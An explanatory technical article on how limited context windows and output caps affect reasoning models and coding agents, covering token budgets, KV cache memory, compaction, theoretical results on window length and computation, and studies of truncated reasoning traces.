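# Reasoning models with short context windows: why chain-of-thought and agentic tasks degrade under tight context limits

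## What fills a context window, and why some windows are short

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. The standing instructions, the user's question, any accompanying documents, and the text the model is producing all count towards that number. Text outside the window has no influence on what the model writes next.

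A few thousand tokens are plenty for a chatbot that answers in a paragraph. Reasoning models need more because they write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer, and the trace takes up space in the window. Agents, which are models that call tools such as a command line or a file reader in a loop until a task is done, often need even more. The text a tool returns, called the tool result, can be one line or a whole source file, and it also goes into the window.

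The big hosted models have context windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Many other models run with windows of between 4,000 and 64,000 tokens, which one long chain of reasoning or a dozen tool results can fill before the task is over.

### One agent loop, request by request

A language model retains nothing of the conversation from one call to the next. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the tools and decides what goes into each request. In the simplest arrangement, every request contains the standing instructions and tool descriptions, followed by the history, which is everything the agent has read and written so far in the task.

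Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. (The figures in this example are invented.) The first request contains the instructions, tool descriptions and user's message, which come to 4,100 tokens. The model writes 300 tokens of reasoning and a call to run the test. The harness runs the test and adds the 1,500-token log, so the second request is 5,900 tokens. The model then uses 200 tokens to call for a source file of 2,500 tokens, which brings the third request to 8,600. An edit of 600 tokens and a confirmation of 100 bring the fourth to 9,300. A second run of the test brings the fifth to 10,950, and the model reports that the test passes. The window had to hold about 11,000 tokens by the end, but the model took in nearly 39,000 over the five requests because each request repeated everything before it.

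Nothing in this loop shortens the history. Earendil, which makes the coding agent Pi, describes in *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) how the history grows until a request exceeds the window and returns an error instead of an answer. The harness can then start an empty conversation, or continue after compaction, which replaces part of the history with something shorter. Pi normally compacts before reaching the limit, at the end of a turn.

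Real sessions are much larger than the example. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, between September 2025 and June 2026. They divided the sessions into steps, each consisting of one call to the model and any tool calls it produced. The median step carried about 119,000 tokens of earlier history, 875 tokens of new input and 214 tokens of output. The context nearly always grew from one step to the next, and when it did, the average increase was 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex, or two to three pages of text.

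Providers differ in whether they keep old reasoning traces in the history. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its models before GPT-5.6 by default dropped the reasoning from earlier turns and carried over only the inputs and visible outputs. The GPT-5.6 models keep the earlier reasoning by default, so it takes up space for longer.

### Window, budget and output limit

"Context limit" can refer to a context window or a context budget. The context window is the hard limit of a model as deployed, while a context budget is a lower limit that an operator or experimenter chooses. For example, *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) held agents to budgets of 45,000, 32,000, 16,000 and 8,000 tokens and compared them with runs that had the model's full window. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments because a budget leaves the model unchanged, whereas a model with a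 short window is usually also small and may fail for that reason alone.

The output limit caps a single response. OpenAI's parameter for it, max_output_tokens, covers both the reasoning and the visible answer. Developers can't read the reasoning, but OpenAI warns that its tokens still occupy the context window, that it bills them as output, and that a problem may take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* includes an example usage record in which 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, which left 162 for the reply.

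If the response reaches the output limit or the end of the window, it stops and returns with the status "incomplete". This can happen before any visible text appears, in which case the developer pays for the input and the reasoning but gets no answer. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers start by reserving at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer, then adjust that number once they know how many tokens their prompts require.

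Together, these limits leave an agent much less room than the advertised window. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, VG and PS (2026) tested agent software developed by their company, Bud Ecosystem, on a model with a window of 49,429 tokens. The software reserves 4,096 tokens for the reply and 512 for message formatting, which leaves 44,821 for the input. In their main experiment, the software began compaction, replacing old text with a summary, at 22,410 tokens. This compaction threshold is half the input limit and about 45% of the full window.

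### Why short windows persist

The main reason is memory. To produce a token, each layer of the model relates it to all the tokens before it, and for that the layer needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. Recomputing them each time would be very slow, so the machine stores them. This store is the KV cache, and its size in a standard design is

KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

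The 2 stands for key and value. The KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values that each layer keeps, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value vector.

A model with around eight billion parameters commonly has 32 layers and 8 KV heads of dimension 128. At 2 bytes per number, the cached keys and values for one token take 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. A window of 32K tokens (32,768) then takes 4 GiB, and one of 128K takes 16 GiB. The model's weights, compressed to four bits each, take about 4 GB, so filling a 32K window roughly doubles the memory in use. On a graphics card with 16 GiB, a 128K cache would leave no room for the model. A server that handles ten long conversations at once needs a separate cache for each, except for any opening text they share.

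Designers can shrink the KV cache by using fewer KV heads, lower precision or forms of attention that skip most earlier tokens. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues note that KV caches usually take up more GPU memory than the model's weights. VG and PS add that longer prompts take longer to process, and that many small models get worse well before their nominal context limit.

Operators of large windows also have a financial reason to set budgets. At each step, the model rereads the whole history from the cache. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal input price for this, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that cache reads made up 59.5% of the cost of the sessions they collected, compared with 11.2% for the models' output.

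The shortest windows are on phones, because a model there needs a relatively small window to run efficiently. Apple's *TN3193*, a technical note for app developers last revised in March 2026, lists a limit of 4,096 tokens per session for the model on the iPhone. Instructions, prompts, tool descriptions, tool results and replies share those tokens, which hold about 3,000 English words. Fewer words fit in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, where Apple counts about one character per token, compared with three or four in Latin script.

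Apple's next on-device model has a larger context window on some phones. Sample code in Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026), a conference talk, prints a context size of 8,192 for the new model. In the forum thread *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly between iPhone 16 and iPhone 17*, a developer who tested a beta of iOS 27 reported a window of 8K on the iPhone 17 Pro Max and 4K on the iPhone 16. On the same 50 test cases, the iPhone 17 Pro Max completed 49 and the iPhone 16 completed 30. The iPhone 16 made 222 tool calls, compared with 67 on the iPhone 17 Pro Max, and some of its runs kept calling tools until the window overflowed. These results show an agent running out of space, but they are a poor measure of the window's effect because the two phones run different models. A reply from Apple confirmed that one model has 3 billion parameters and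 the other has 20 billion.

The conference talk also introduced a much bigger model that runs on Apple's servers and reasons before it answers. Its window is 32,000 tokens, so a current mass-market product uses a reasoning model with a short window, and the combination isn't limited to hobbyists' laptops.

On people's own computers, the default settings often determine the window's length. Ollama's *Context length* lists the defaults for Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, by the graphics card's memory: 4K tokens below 24 GiB, 32K from 24 to 48 GiB, and 256K from 48 GiB up. The same page recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents, coding tools and web search, so an agent run with the default on a card under 24 GiB gets about a sixteenth of the recommended window. llama.cpp, a similar program, by default adjusts unset options to fit the device's memory, and Debian's manual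 page for it gives 4,096 tokens as the smallest window it will choose. VG and PS give 8K to 64K as the usual range for small models on a single GPU, a desktop accelerator or an ordinary processor.

### What an agent's tokens consist of

On a hard mathematics problem, the reasoning trace may make up nearly all of the context, but agents fill their windows differently. Nguyen and colleagues broke down the context of GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. With no compaction, tool results made up 56.0% of the tokens and tool calls 28.0%. Tool calls can be long because a call that writes a file includes the file's whole text. The other 16% was the instructions, the task and the model's own analyses and plans, and Nguyen and colleagues did not consider the analyses and plans a major source of bloat. These figures cover one model on one benchmark,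 but the developers' sessions show a similar pattern. Codex reports its reasoning tokens separately, and the totals in Zhu and colleagues' data work out to about 170 per step, far fewer than the 1,838 tokens by which the context typically grew.

Of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, 9.7% went through at least one compaction, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. Most compactions (86.5%) happened in the middle of the agent's work, not when the user had just sent a message. At least one compaction occurred in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude Code sessions, a gap that Zhu and colleagues attribute to Codex's shorter window. The shorter window is probably part of the reason, but the Codex sessions were also much longer, averaging about 136 steps against 52, and longer sessions would compact more often in any window.

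These percentages apply only to large windows. Zhu and colleagues counted a compaction when the context fell by at least 64,000 tokens in one step from near the session's peak and did not soon recover. An agent with a 32K window never holds that many tokens, so none of its compactions would be counted.

### A ledger for 32K tokens

The table shows how many steps fit into a 32,768-token window when the operator reserves different amounts of space for the model's next response. The three amounts are OpenAI's starting recommendation, a middle value, and the 4,096 plus 512 tokens that Bud's software reserves by default. The calculation assumes that the instructions, tool descriptions and task take 4,000 tokens, although harnesses differ widely and some use much more. It also assumes that each step adds 1,800 tokens, close to the average growth in both Claude Code and Codex.

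| | Reserve of 25,000 (OpenAI) | Reserve of 8,000 | Reserve of 4,608 (VG and PS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 32,768 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Instructions and task (assumed) | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Left for history | 3,768 | 20,768 | 24,160 |
| Steps that fit, at 1,800 tokens each | 2 | 11 | 13 |

Steps in the developers' sessions contained 1.2 tool calls on average, so the last line is also roughly the number of tool results. With the recommended reserve, an agent can run a test and open one file before it has to start discarding earlier context. With the smallest reserve it gets thirteen steps, but once the history is full, any response that needs more than about 4,000 tokens of reasoning may hit the end of the window. Compacting at half the input budget, as in VG and PS's main experiment, would begin after the sixth step.

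The average also conceals large differences between steps. One test log of 10,000 tokens takes the place of five or six ordinary steps.

Eleven or thirteen steps is enough for much everyday work. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median user instruction led to one step beyond the first, and the mean was 7.8. But one instruction in ten led to 20 or more, and one in a hundred to 86 or more. The whole session is the better comparison, because the context also holds the history of earlier instructions. The median for a session was 15.

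## How much memory a chain of reasoning needs

The ledger counts the whole history as having to stay in the window, though often much of it could be dropped. A person adding up a long column of figures needs only the running total and their place in the column. Computer scientists therefore measure a computation's time, the number of steps it takes, separately from its space, the most it has to hold at any one moment. A context window limits space, but an ordinary reasoning trace keeps every step in the window, so its space grows as fast as its time.

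### Steps and memory in a small search

Suppose x, y and z can each be true or false, and the task is to find values that meet three conditions:

1. x or y is true.
2. x is false or z is true.
3. x is false or z is false.

A simple method starts with all three true and changes z first, then y, then x. When x and y are true, z = true breaks condition 3 and z = false breaks condition 2. The same two failures occur when x is true and y is false. The fifth attempt, with x false and y and z true, meets all three conditions.

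The search took five attempts but never had to hold more than the conditions and the three current values. Because the order of attempts is fixed, the current values show which combinations have already failed. With n unknowns, the method may need 2ⁿ attempts, but it still holds only the conditions and n values.

Problems of this kind are called Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. Real solvers skip many combinations, but no known method avoids exponential growth on the hardest cases. Suppose a model writes out every attempt, using 20 tokens for each. Ten unknowns take up to 20,480 tokens, which fit in a 32K window, but eleven take up to 40,960, which are too many, and twenty take up to about 21 million. In all three cases, the values the model is currently trying would fit on one line.

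*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) gives the general limit for a model that only appends to its trace. In a window of S tokens, the model can carry out any computation of up to about S steps, but none that needs much more than S² steps, because it can write at most S tokens and producing each one takes about S operations.

### The window as a queue

The Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. Its head moves along a tape of cells, one cell per step, and reads and rewrites symbols according to a fixed table of rules. Time is the number of steps the machine takes, and space is the number of cells it uses. The class SPACE[s(n)] contains the yes/no problems that some Turing machine can decide using on the order of s(n) cells, where n is the length of the input.

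Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, defined a matching class for transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. WINDOW[s(n)] contains the problems that a transformer of fixed size can decide with a window on the order of s(n) tokens and a trace of any length. Fixed size means that neither the number of parameters nor the bits in each parameter grow with the input. Their theorem is

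WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)], for every non-decreasing s(n) ≥ n.

The window has to be about as long as the memory the computation needs, however many steps it takes. The condition s(n) ≥ n means that the window must at least hold the input.

The proof has two directions. The first shows that if a transformer solves a problem in a window of s tokens, a Turing machine can solve it using on the order of s tape cells. The machine keeps the last s tokens on its tape and computes the next token in a scratch area of about the same size. It then adds the new token, deletes the oldest one and wipes the scratch area. Because the machine reuses the same cells at every step, its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the trace.

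The reverse direction is harder, because a transformer can't overwrite a token the way a Turing machine overwrites a cell. Li and Wang avoid this problem by using a Post machine, a model of computation whose only memory is a queue. At each step it removes the symbol at the front and adds one at the back. It can imitate a tape by keeping the tape's contents in the queue and moving symbols from the front to the back until it reaches the cell it needs.

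A sliding context window works as a queue, since the oldest token drops out as the model writes a new one. Li and Wang's transformer has one layer and one attention head, which picks out the oldest token in the window to get the symbol at the front of the queue. The newest token carries the machine's current state. A small network combines the two, looks up the matching rule, and produces a token with the new symbol and the new state. To keep any information, the model must write it again before the token holding it leaves the window.

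This copying makes the trace very long. Simulating one step of the Turing machine may take a full pass through the queue, so a computation of t steps in s cells takes on the order of t × s tokens. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps in 1,000 cells could take a billion tokens.

*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025), a later paper by the same two researchers, removes most of this overhead by replacing the single queue with several queues of geometrically increasing size. The smallest queues handle most of the reading and writing, and the large ones are rarely used. Each Turing machine step then takes on the order of sᶜ tokens instead of s, and enough layers and attention heads can make c arbitrarily small. With 6,000 heads in total, which is within the range of modern models, sᶜ is at most 2 for any practical memory size.

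The theorem matters because many computations need far less memory than time. SAT and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban need only a polynomial amount of memory, but most theorists believe that the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial. Li and Wang also cite Ryan Williams's 2025 proof that any computation of t steps can run in space on the order of √(t log t). For a million steps, that is about 4,500 cells, again ignoring constant factors. The low-memory version may take vastly more steps, so the result doesn't offer a way to shorten reasoning.

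### Erasing finished work

Both constructions by Li and Wang let old text slide out of the window in order of age. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, let the model mark the text that it has finished with. The model writes three special markers, here called CALL, SEP and RETURN, and as soon as it writes RETURN, a simple program applies one rule:

C CALL T SEP A RETURN ⇒ C A

C is the context so far, T is the working, and A is the answer. In the search above, the parts could be as follows.

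| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| C | The three conditions. Try x = true. |
| T | y = true: z = true breaks condition 3, z = false breaks condition 2. y = false: z = true breaks condition 3, z = false breaks condition 2. |
| A | No solution with x = true. |

After the deletion, the window holds "The three conditions. Try x = true. No solution with x = true." The model then tries x = false without the four failed attempts in its window. Calls can be nested, so the model could also have wrapped each value of y in its own call. The window would then hold the finished results along the current path and the one branch still open, far less than the whole tree of attempts.

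If the answer begins with a new CALL, the model discards its working and continues from a summary, a shorter restatement of the problem. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that a fixed transformer can simulate any Turing machine that runs for T steps and uses S cells, with on the order of T tokens and a longest sequence on the order of S. Summarising after every token would multiply the work by about S, and waiting too long would let the text outgrow the window. In the proof, the model therefore summarises whenever the summary would be less than half as long as the current text.

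The table compares these constructions with a 2024 proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal for ordinary traces. The input has length n, and the Turing machine takes t steps and uses s cells.

| Construction | Window | Tokens written | Numerical precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace (Merrill and Sabharwal) | n + t | order of t | grows slowly with t |
| PENCIL (Yang and colleagues) | order of s | order of t | grows slowly with t |
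| One queue (Li and Wang) | order of s | order of t × s | fixed |
| Several queues (Li and Wang) | order of s | order of t × sᶜ | fixed |

PENCIL is also a training method. Yang and colleagues ran standard solving algorithms, recorded each step with the markers in place, and trained small transformers from scratch to continue the recordings. They tested SAT and quantified Boolean formulas (QBF). QBF adds "for every" and "there is some" to the unknowns and is among the hardest problems that can be solved with polynomial memory. With ten unknowns, deletion cut the longest sequence from 151,661 tokens to 649 for QBF, and from 13,804 to 2,507 for SAT.

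SAT probably gains less because its solver prunes the search, which leaves less to delete, and because its traces include the remaining formula at each call, whereas a QBF trace gives only the next unknown.

All the models had 10.6 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens. The table shows the percentage of 100 unseen problems that each solved.

| Number of unknowns | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
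| SAT, no reasoning | 66 | 51 | 46 | 51 | 51 |
| SAT, ordinary trace | 100 | 99 | 84 | 63 | 50 |
| SAT, PENCIL | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| QBF, no reasoning | 90 | 68 | 60 | 69 | 66 |
| QBF, ordinary trace | 100 | 94 | 74 | 72 | 73 |
| QBF, PENCIL | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Half the SAT problems have a solution, so guessing would score 50%. By ten unknowns, the ordinary trace doesn't help on SAT and helps very little on QBF, where the paper's running text gives an even lower score of 61%.

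The third task was Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver works out from clues which of five neighbours owns the fish. A model with 25 million parameters and the same 2,048-token window solved 97% of the 5×5 puzzles with PENCIL and 25% with an ordinary trace, compared with 20% for guessing. On 3×3 puzzles both methods scored 99%. The longest 5×5 sequence was 151,192 tokens without deletion and 3,335 with it. Even 3,335 tokens is a lot for a puzzle with 25 unknowns, so memory "on the order of s" can still involve a large constant factor when a model writes its intermediate results in words.

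The longest PENCIL sequences for SAT and Einstein's puzzle were longer than the window, so Yang and colleagues truncated them. This may be why the models reproduced only 83% and 78% of the solver's steps at the largest sizes, even though nearly all their answers were right.

### Trained models and the theorems

Li and Wang chose their transformer's weights by hand, so their proof shows that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether training would find them. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, call the first property expressivity and the second learnability. They note that transformers are hard to train even on some simple tasks that are well within their theoretical capabilities.

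To compare the two, they trained small transformers to imitate a standard Sudoku solver. Some models wrote one ordinary trace. Others worked in segments of 512 tokens, ended each with a summary of the solver's state, and carried over only that summary. A six-layer model learned the segmented version well. A model of the same size trained on ordinary traces of up to 16,384 tokens did badly even on traces much shorter than that. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while doubling the numerical precision had almost no effect. So long traces hurt the small model even though nothing had been cut from them.

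Brösamle and Eckstein also trained a larger segmented model, with twelve layers, on puzzles whose full traces were at most 4,096 tokens long. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles, and 92 of the 100 hardest, which need between one and nine million tokens each. It could do this because the solver's state takes up the same amount of space in a hard Sudoku as in an easy one. A model also has to be almost perfectly accurate at each step to finish traces this long, and 92 successes in 100 imply fewer than one fatal mistake in about ten million tokens.

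Sudoku is a favourable case because the solver's state is small, and the experimenters knew exactly what belonged in it and trained the model on correct summaries. Someone proving a theorem or tracking down a bug often can't tell which early details will matter later. Larger models that reason in segments have to learn for themselves which details to keep.

The recursive models in a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues solve a sub-problem by calling a fresh copy of themselves. The copy works in an empty context and returns only its answer, while a program stores the paused contexts outside the window. Yang and colleagues prove that no method that keeps a single running text, including summarising, can get beyond SPACE[S] in a window of S tokens. If calls can nest to any depth, recursive models can handle computations that take time exponential in S, because the stored contexts serve as extra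 memory. This advantage disappears if the depth of nesting has a fixed limit. Recursion also does not help with a long input that a single call has to read in full.

They then trained three copies of a 3.2-million-parameter model to search positions in 4×4 Go. The context reached at most 16,356 tokens for the ordinary trace, 595 for PENCIL and 54 for the recursive model. On positions like those in training, the models reproduced the solver's entire search in 73.4%, 71.0% and 91.8% of cases, respectively. On searches longer than any in training, they did so in 1.0%, 5.6% and 38.5% of cases. The test is strict because a single wrong step fails the whole trace, and all three models named the right winner more than 96% of the time on positions like those in training. Although PENCIL's context was about 1/27 as long as the ordinary trace's, its model was only slightly better at longer searches.

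These were all small models trained on a single algorithm. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) instead used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large model that Google had already trained. The paper gives 2,027 rules that together simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Each rule looks at the first two symbols of a string and gives one or two symbols to add at the end. With a single prompt and no randomness in its output, Gemini applied every rule correctly.

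This is good evidence that a trained model can carry out single steps without error. It is weaker evidence about reasoning in a short window, because Schuurmans and colleagues supplied the procedure, and the string that served as memory can grow without limit outside the context window.

### Fixed windows and the program around them

Turing completeness usually means that, for any computable function, one fixed system can compute it on inputs of every length. In Li and Wang's theorem, the window has to grow with the problem, whereas a deployed model's window stays the same size. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that the theorem therefore describes a family of models, one for each problem size, much as an engineer would need a new circuit for each input length.

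The objection is partly about terminology. Li and Wang state that the window must be long enough, and in their construction only the encoding of positions changes as the window grows. The equivalence between window length and memory holds either way. But anyone running a model with a 32K window is realistically working with a fixed window.

Cui and colleagues describe a deployed system as three parts: the transformer, the rule that picks each next token, and the context manager, the part of the harness that fills the window. They keep the first two fixed and compare different context managers.

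**Summarising.** The manager fills the window, has the model replace the contents with a summary, and then reads in more of the input. Everything the system keeps fits in one window, and it never goes back to text it has replaced. It can therefore compute no more than a Turing machine with a constant number of cells. It can't add binary numbers of arbitrary length or check whether two arbitrarily long strings match.

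In the appending method, the manager shows the model the front of the string, removes one token from it and adds the model's output at the end, much as Schuurmans and colleagues did. The string stays the same length as the input, so the system has the same computational power as a machine whose memory grows in proportion to the input.

**Reading and writing an outside memory.** Here the system can reach the full power of a Turing machine.

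A fixed context window gives a model a constant amount of memory, but that constant is large. A window of 32,768 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold about 10¹⁶³⁸⁴⁰ different texts, far more than any real task uses. The limit matters when a task depends on more detail than the window can hold. Suppose an agent has to check that two logs of 100,000 tokens each are identical, and it compresses the first to a page before opening the second. Many different logs would compress to the same page, so no model, however capable, could always detect a difference.

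An agent that can reopen the first log doesn't have this problem, and one that can run a comparison program barely needs to read either log. Cui and colleagues point out that if the context manager can execute Python, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever model it uses, so they exclude such tools from their comparison. They also warn that Turing-completeness doesn't show that a model can learn a solution or use it reliably, and they ask theorists to state results for specific token and memory budgets.

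## What happens when reasoning is cut off before it finishes

The constructions in Li and Wang and in Yang et al. let a model write for as long as it needs. A deployed model has an output limit and a context window that doesn't slide, so its reasoning sometimes stops in the middle of an argument.

In an example with invented figures, a user gives a model a competition problem with an output limit of 8,000 tokens. The model uses 5,000 tokens on an approach that fails, then starts another that would take 4,000. At token 8,000 the response ends partway through a line of algebra. The harness can return the empty answer or search the trace for something that looks like a result, such as the last number. If the harness had intervened at 7,500 tokens, it could have closed the reasoning and left the model 500 tokens to answer from what it had. It could also continue from a summary in a fresh window,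 though that has its own drawbacks.

### Responses that never reach an answer

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, measured how often models reach their output limit without answering. They ran seven open-weight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of programming tasks with an output limit of 32K tokens. These models write a marker when they move from reasoning to answering, and Twist and colleagues counted an overflow whenever a response reached the limit without it.

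Overflow was rare for most models on short, simple functions, although NVIDIA's OpenReason-7B overflowed on 27.7% of them. On harder tasks, several models overflowed in more than half of their responses. Long programs were not the only cause, since three of the seven models also overflowed often when they only had to find an input that would make a short Python function return a given output.

Of the overflowing responses, 94% contained a loop, which Twist and colleagues defined as a repeated passage of at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. Among responses that reasoned for more than 16K tokens and still answered, 99% had no loop. A larger window would therefore probably have produced only more repetition in most of these failures. But the experiment always took the model's most likely next token, and some randomness might have broken some of the loops.

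With a much smaller cap, even very large models fail because they run out of tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) lists a trillion-parameter Kimi model at 0.0% on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. Its responses averaged exactly 2,048 tokens, so almost certainly every one hit a cap of that size. The score is therefore very little evidence of the model's mathematical ability. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) notes that when unfinished responses count as wrong, a fixed budget confounds the length of the reasoning with whether it finishes. In that work, one 2-billion-parameter model left 62.5% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems unfinished at 16,384 tokens.

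### What an unfinished trace is worth

In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Nie, Liu and colleagues separated finished traces from unfinished ones. They ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, with a cap of 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together. With reasoning on, the model scored 56.9%. With reasoning off, it scored 93.1%. They broke the lower score down as follows:

accuracy = F × (accuracy of finished traces) + (1 − F) × (accuracy of unfinished traces)

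F is the share of traces that finish within the cap, which was 37.4% here. Finished traces were right 99.0% of the time, and searching the unfinished ones for an answer gave the right one 31.8% of the time, so overall accuracy was 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%. The formula only splits accuracy into parts, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows that nearly all the loss came from traces that hit the cap. The 99.0% is higher than it would be across all problems, because the ones a model finishes in under 512 tokens are probably easier.

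Reasoning matched the accuracy of answering without reasoning on GSM8K only at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where it used 744 tokens on average, compared with 153 without reasoning. On MATH-500, a harder set, accuracy at that cap was still lower with reasoning (54.8%) than without it (68.4%).

Nie and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty grows with model size is doubtful. They base it on scores at 512 tokens with reasoning on, where a 9-billion-parameter model scored 15.5% and a 27-billion-parameter model scored 18.4%. But these two models belong to a newer generation, Qwen3.5, than the smaller ones, and the whole drop in accuracy occurs between the 8-billion and 9-billion models. Longer reasoning traces in the newer generation would explain the drop as well as size does. Twist and colleagues compared three model sizes within Qwen3 at 32K tokens and found that the larger models overflowed less.

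Unfinished reasoning can still help if the model has room to use it. Nie and colleagues passed the unfinished trace back to the same model with reasoning off and a separate allowance for the answer. On MATH-500, this extra pass added 12.2 points when traces were capped at 2,048 tokens and 2.2 points at 4,096, where far fewer traces hit the cap. Twist and colleagues got a similar effect by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker at a set point. CodeReason-7B improved the most, scoring almost 20 points higher than when left to run. Most of the other models did best with at least some reasoning before the marker, but OpenReason-7B did best with none. Twist and colleagues picked the best insertion points after the fact, so an operator who has to choose one beforehand should expect smaller gains.

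How much a partial trace helps depends on the task. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested small models on choosing an auction bid from a menu, which they did by working out the value of each option in turn. With seven options, the median trace needed 544 to 840 tokens, depending on the model, to get through the list. Once the list was complete, the models whose losses came mainly from the token cap chose correctly 84 to 89% of the time, and with up to 4,096 tokens they recovered 99 to 100% of the losses the cap had caused. A list that stops at the fourth option is a poor basis for a choice because the best option may come later, but a half-finished calculation may already contain most of what the answer needs.

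Another model may also answer more accurately from a partial trace than the model that wrote it. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), Jev, a decision model that picks among given options without writing reasoning, read traces from seven other models on multiple-choice questions. When traces were limited to 1,500 tokens, Jev was 8.6 points more accurate on the questions with cut-off traces than the original models were when forced to answer. At 500 tokens, the original models' forced answers averaged 65.5% accuracy, while Jev got 68.0% from the questions alone.

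### Cut-off reasoning compared with none

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) provide the most cited evidence that a partial trace can do active harm, in *Broken Chains*. They tested four large models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, on GSM8K, AIME and HMMT, a university-run tournament for school students. Using system prompts, they told each model to reason in one of five ways: only in code, only in prose comments, in both, in ordinary chain of thought, or not at all. They first measured how many tokens each model used in each format without a limit, then repeated the runs with limits of 10, 30, 50 and 70% of that number.

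DeepSeek and Gemini scored lower with a cut-off chain of thought than with no reasoning. At the 50% limit, DeepSeek scored 17% with its chain of thought cut off and 53% with no reasoning. At the 30% limit, it scored 7% and 47%, respectively. Gemini scored 17% and 67% at the 10% limit. Grok scored 80 to 90% at the 30% limit whether it reasoned in code, in comments or in an ordinary chain of thought, while GPT-5.1 scored 10 to 27%. At the 10% limit, Grok still scored 83% with a chain of thought, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek scored 0%.

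Su and colleagues hypothesize that cutting off a chain of thought leaves the model in an inconsistent state, with quantities introduced but never worked out, and that a model forced to answer from there produces an ending that contradicts its earlier reasoning. This may be right, but the scores alone can't establish it, because a response that ended before giving any answer would also count as a failure. Testing the hypothesis would require counting blank answers separately from wrong ones. Nie and colleagues and Twist and colleagues both got gains by forcing an answer from unfinished traces, which suggests that missing answers account for much of the drop in scores, at least for smaller models.

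Reasoning in code held up better than reasoning in prose. With code, Gemini scored 43% at the 30% limit and 47% at the 50% limit, but with comments it scored 0% at both. The models may have written short programs that fit within the limits, leaving the computer to do the arithmetic that prose has to spell out. Su and colleagues suggest instead that half a program still conveys its intent, as an unfinished loop still signals repetition. That seems less likely, because they ran the code to get the answers, and half a program usually prints nothing.

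The design limits what the numbers can bear in other ways.

- The appendix describes the budget tests as run on AIME problems, and every score quoted from them is a whole number of thirtieths. That fits a single year's thirty questions. DeepSeek's 53% against 17% would then be 16 problems against 5, which is a real difference, while the 43% and 47% for Gemini's code differ by one problem.
- The limits are percentages of what each format normally uses, so "50%" is probably a long text for a chain of thought and a short one for a direct answer. DeepSeek's cut-off traces therefore very likely had more tokens than its direct answers, and still did worse.
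- A prompt can't guarantee that a model doesn't reason. An AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits. If Gemini's direct responses had contained only that, a tenth of their length would have left no room for an answer, yet it scored 67%. Either the responses contained some working, or the limits were looser than the percentages imply.

Su and colleagues note that all three benchmarks test mathematics. The study does not show how a cut-off trace affects other kinds of task, such as an agent choosing its next command.

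### Long inputs and a 16K allowance

*Broken Chains* set token limits well below what the models would otherwise have used. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) used a limit intended to be generous. Its twelve datasets have inputs from 8K to 512K tokens. In half of them, the model has to follow a state through many changes, and in the other half it has to learn a pattern from many examples. Reasoning models got 16,384 tokens on top of what the answer needed and were told to finish within that allowance. Many of them, especially the Qwen models, still used it all on some tasks without giving an answer.

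In one task, there are 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. The input is a long list of swaps, and the task is to find where the balls are on one table. This requires remembering only three positions and following about one swap in a hundred. A Qwen model given a 128K-token input instead wrote out the swaps for every table in order, and had reached swap 817 when its token allowance ran out. This method made the trace about as long as the input.

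The scores by input length fit this account. Yen and colleagues express results in standard deviations from the mean over all models and lengths. On state tracking with 8K inputs, the reasoning model Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.51 higher than its base model, which answers directly. It scored 0.52 lower with 16K inputs and 0.73 lower with 128K inputs. A model with 16K tokens for its reasoning and answer can work through an 8K list line by line, but doing the same with a 16K list would leave no room to answer.

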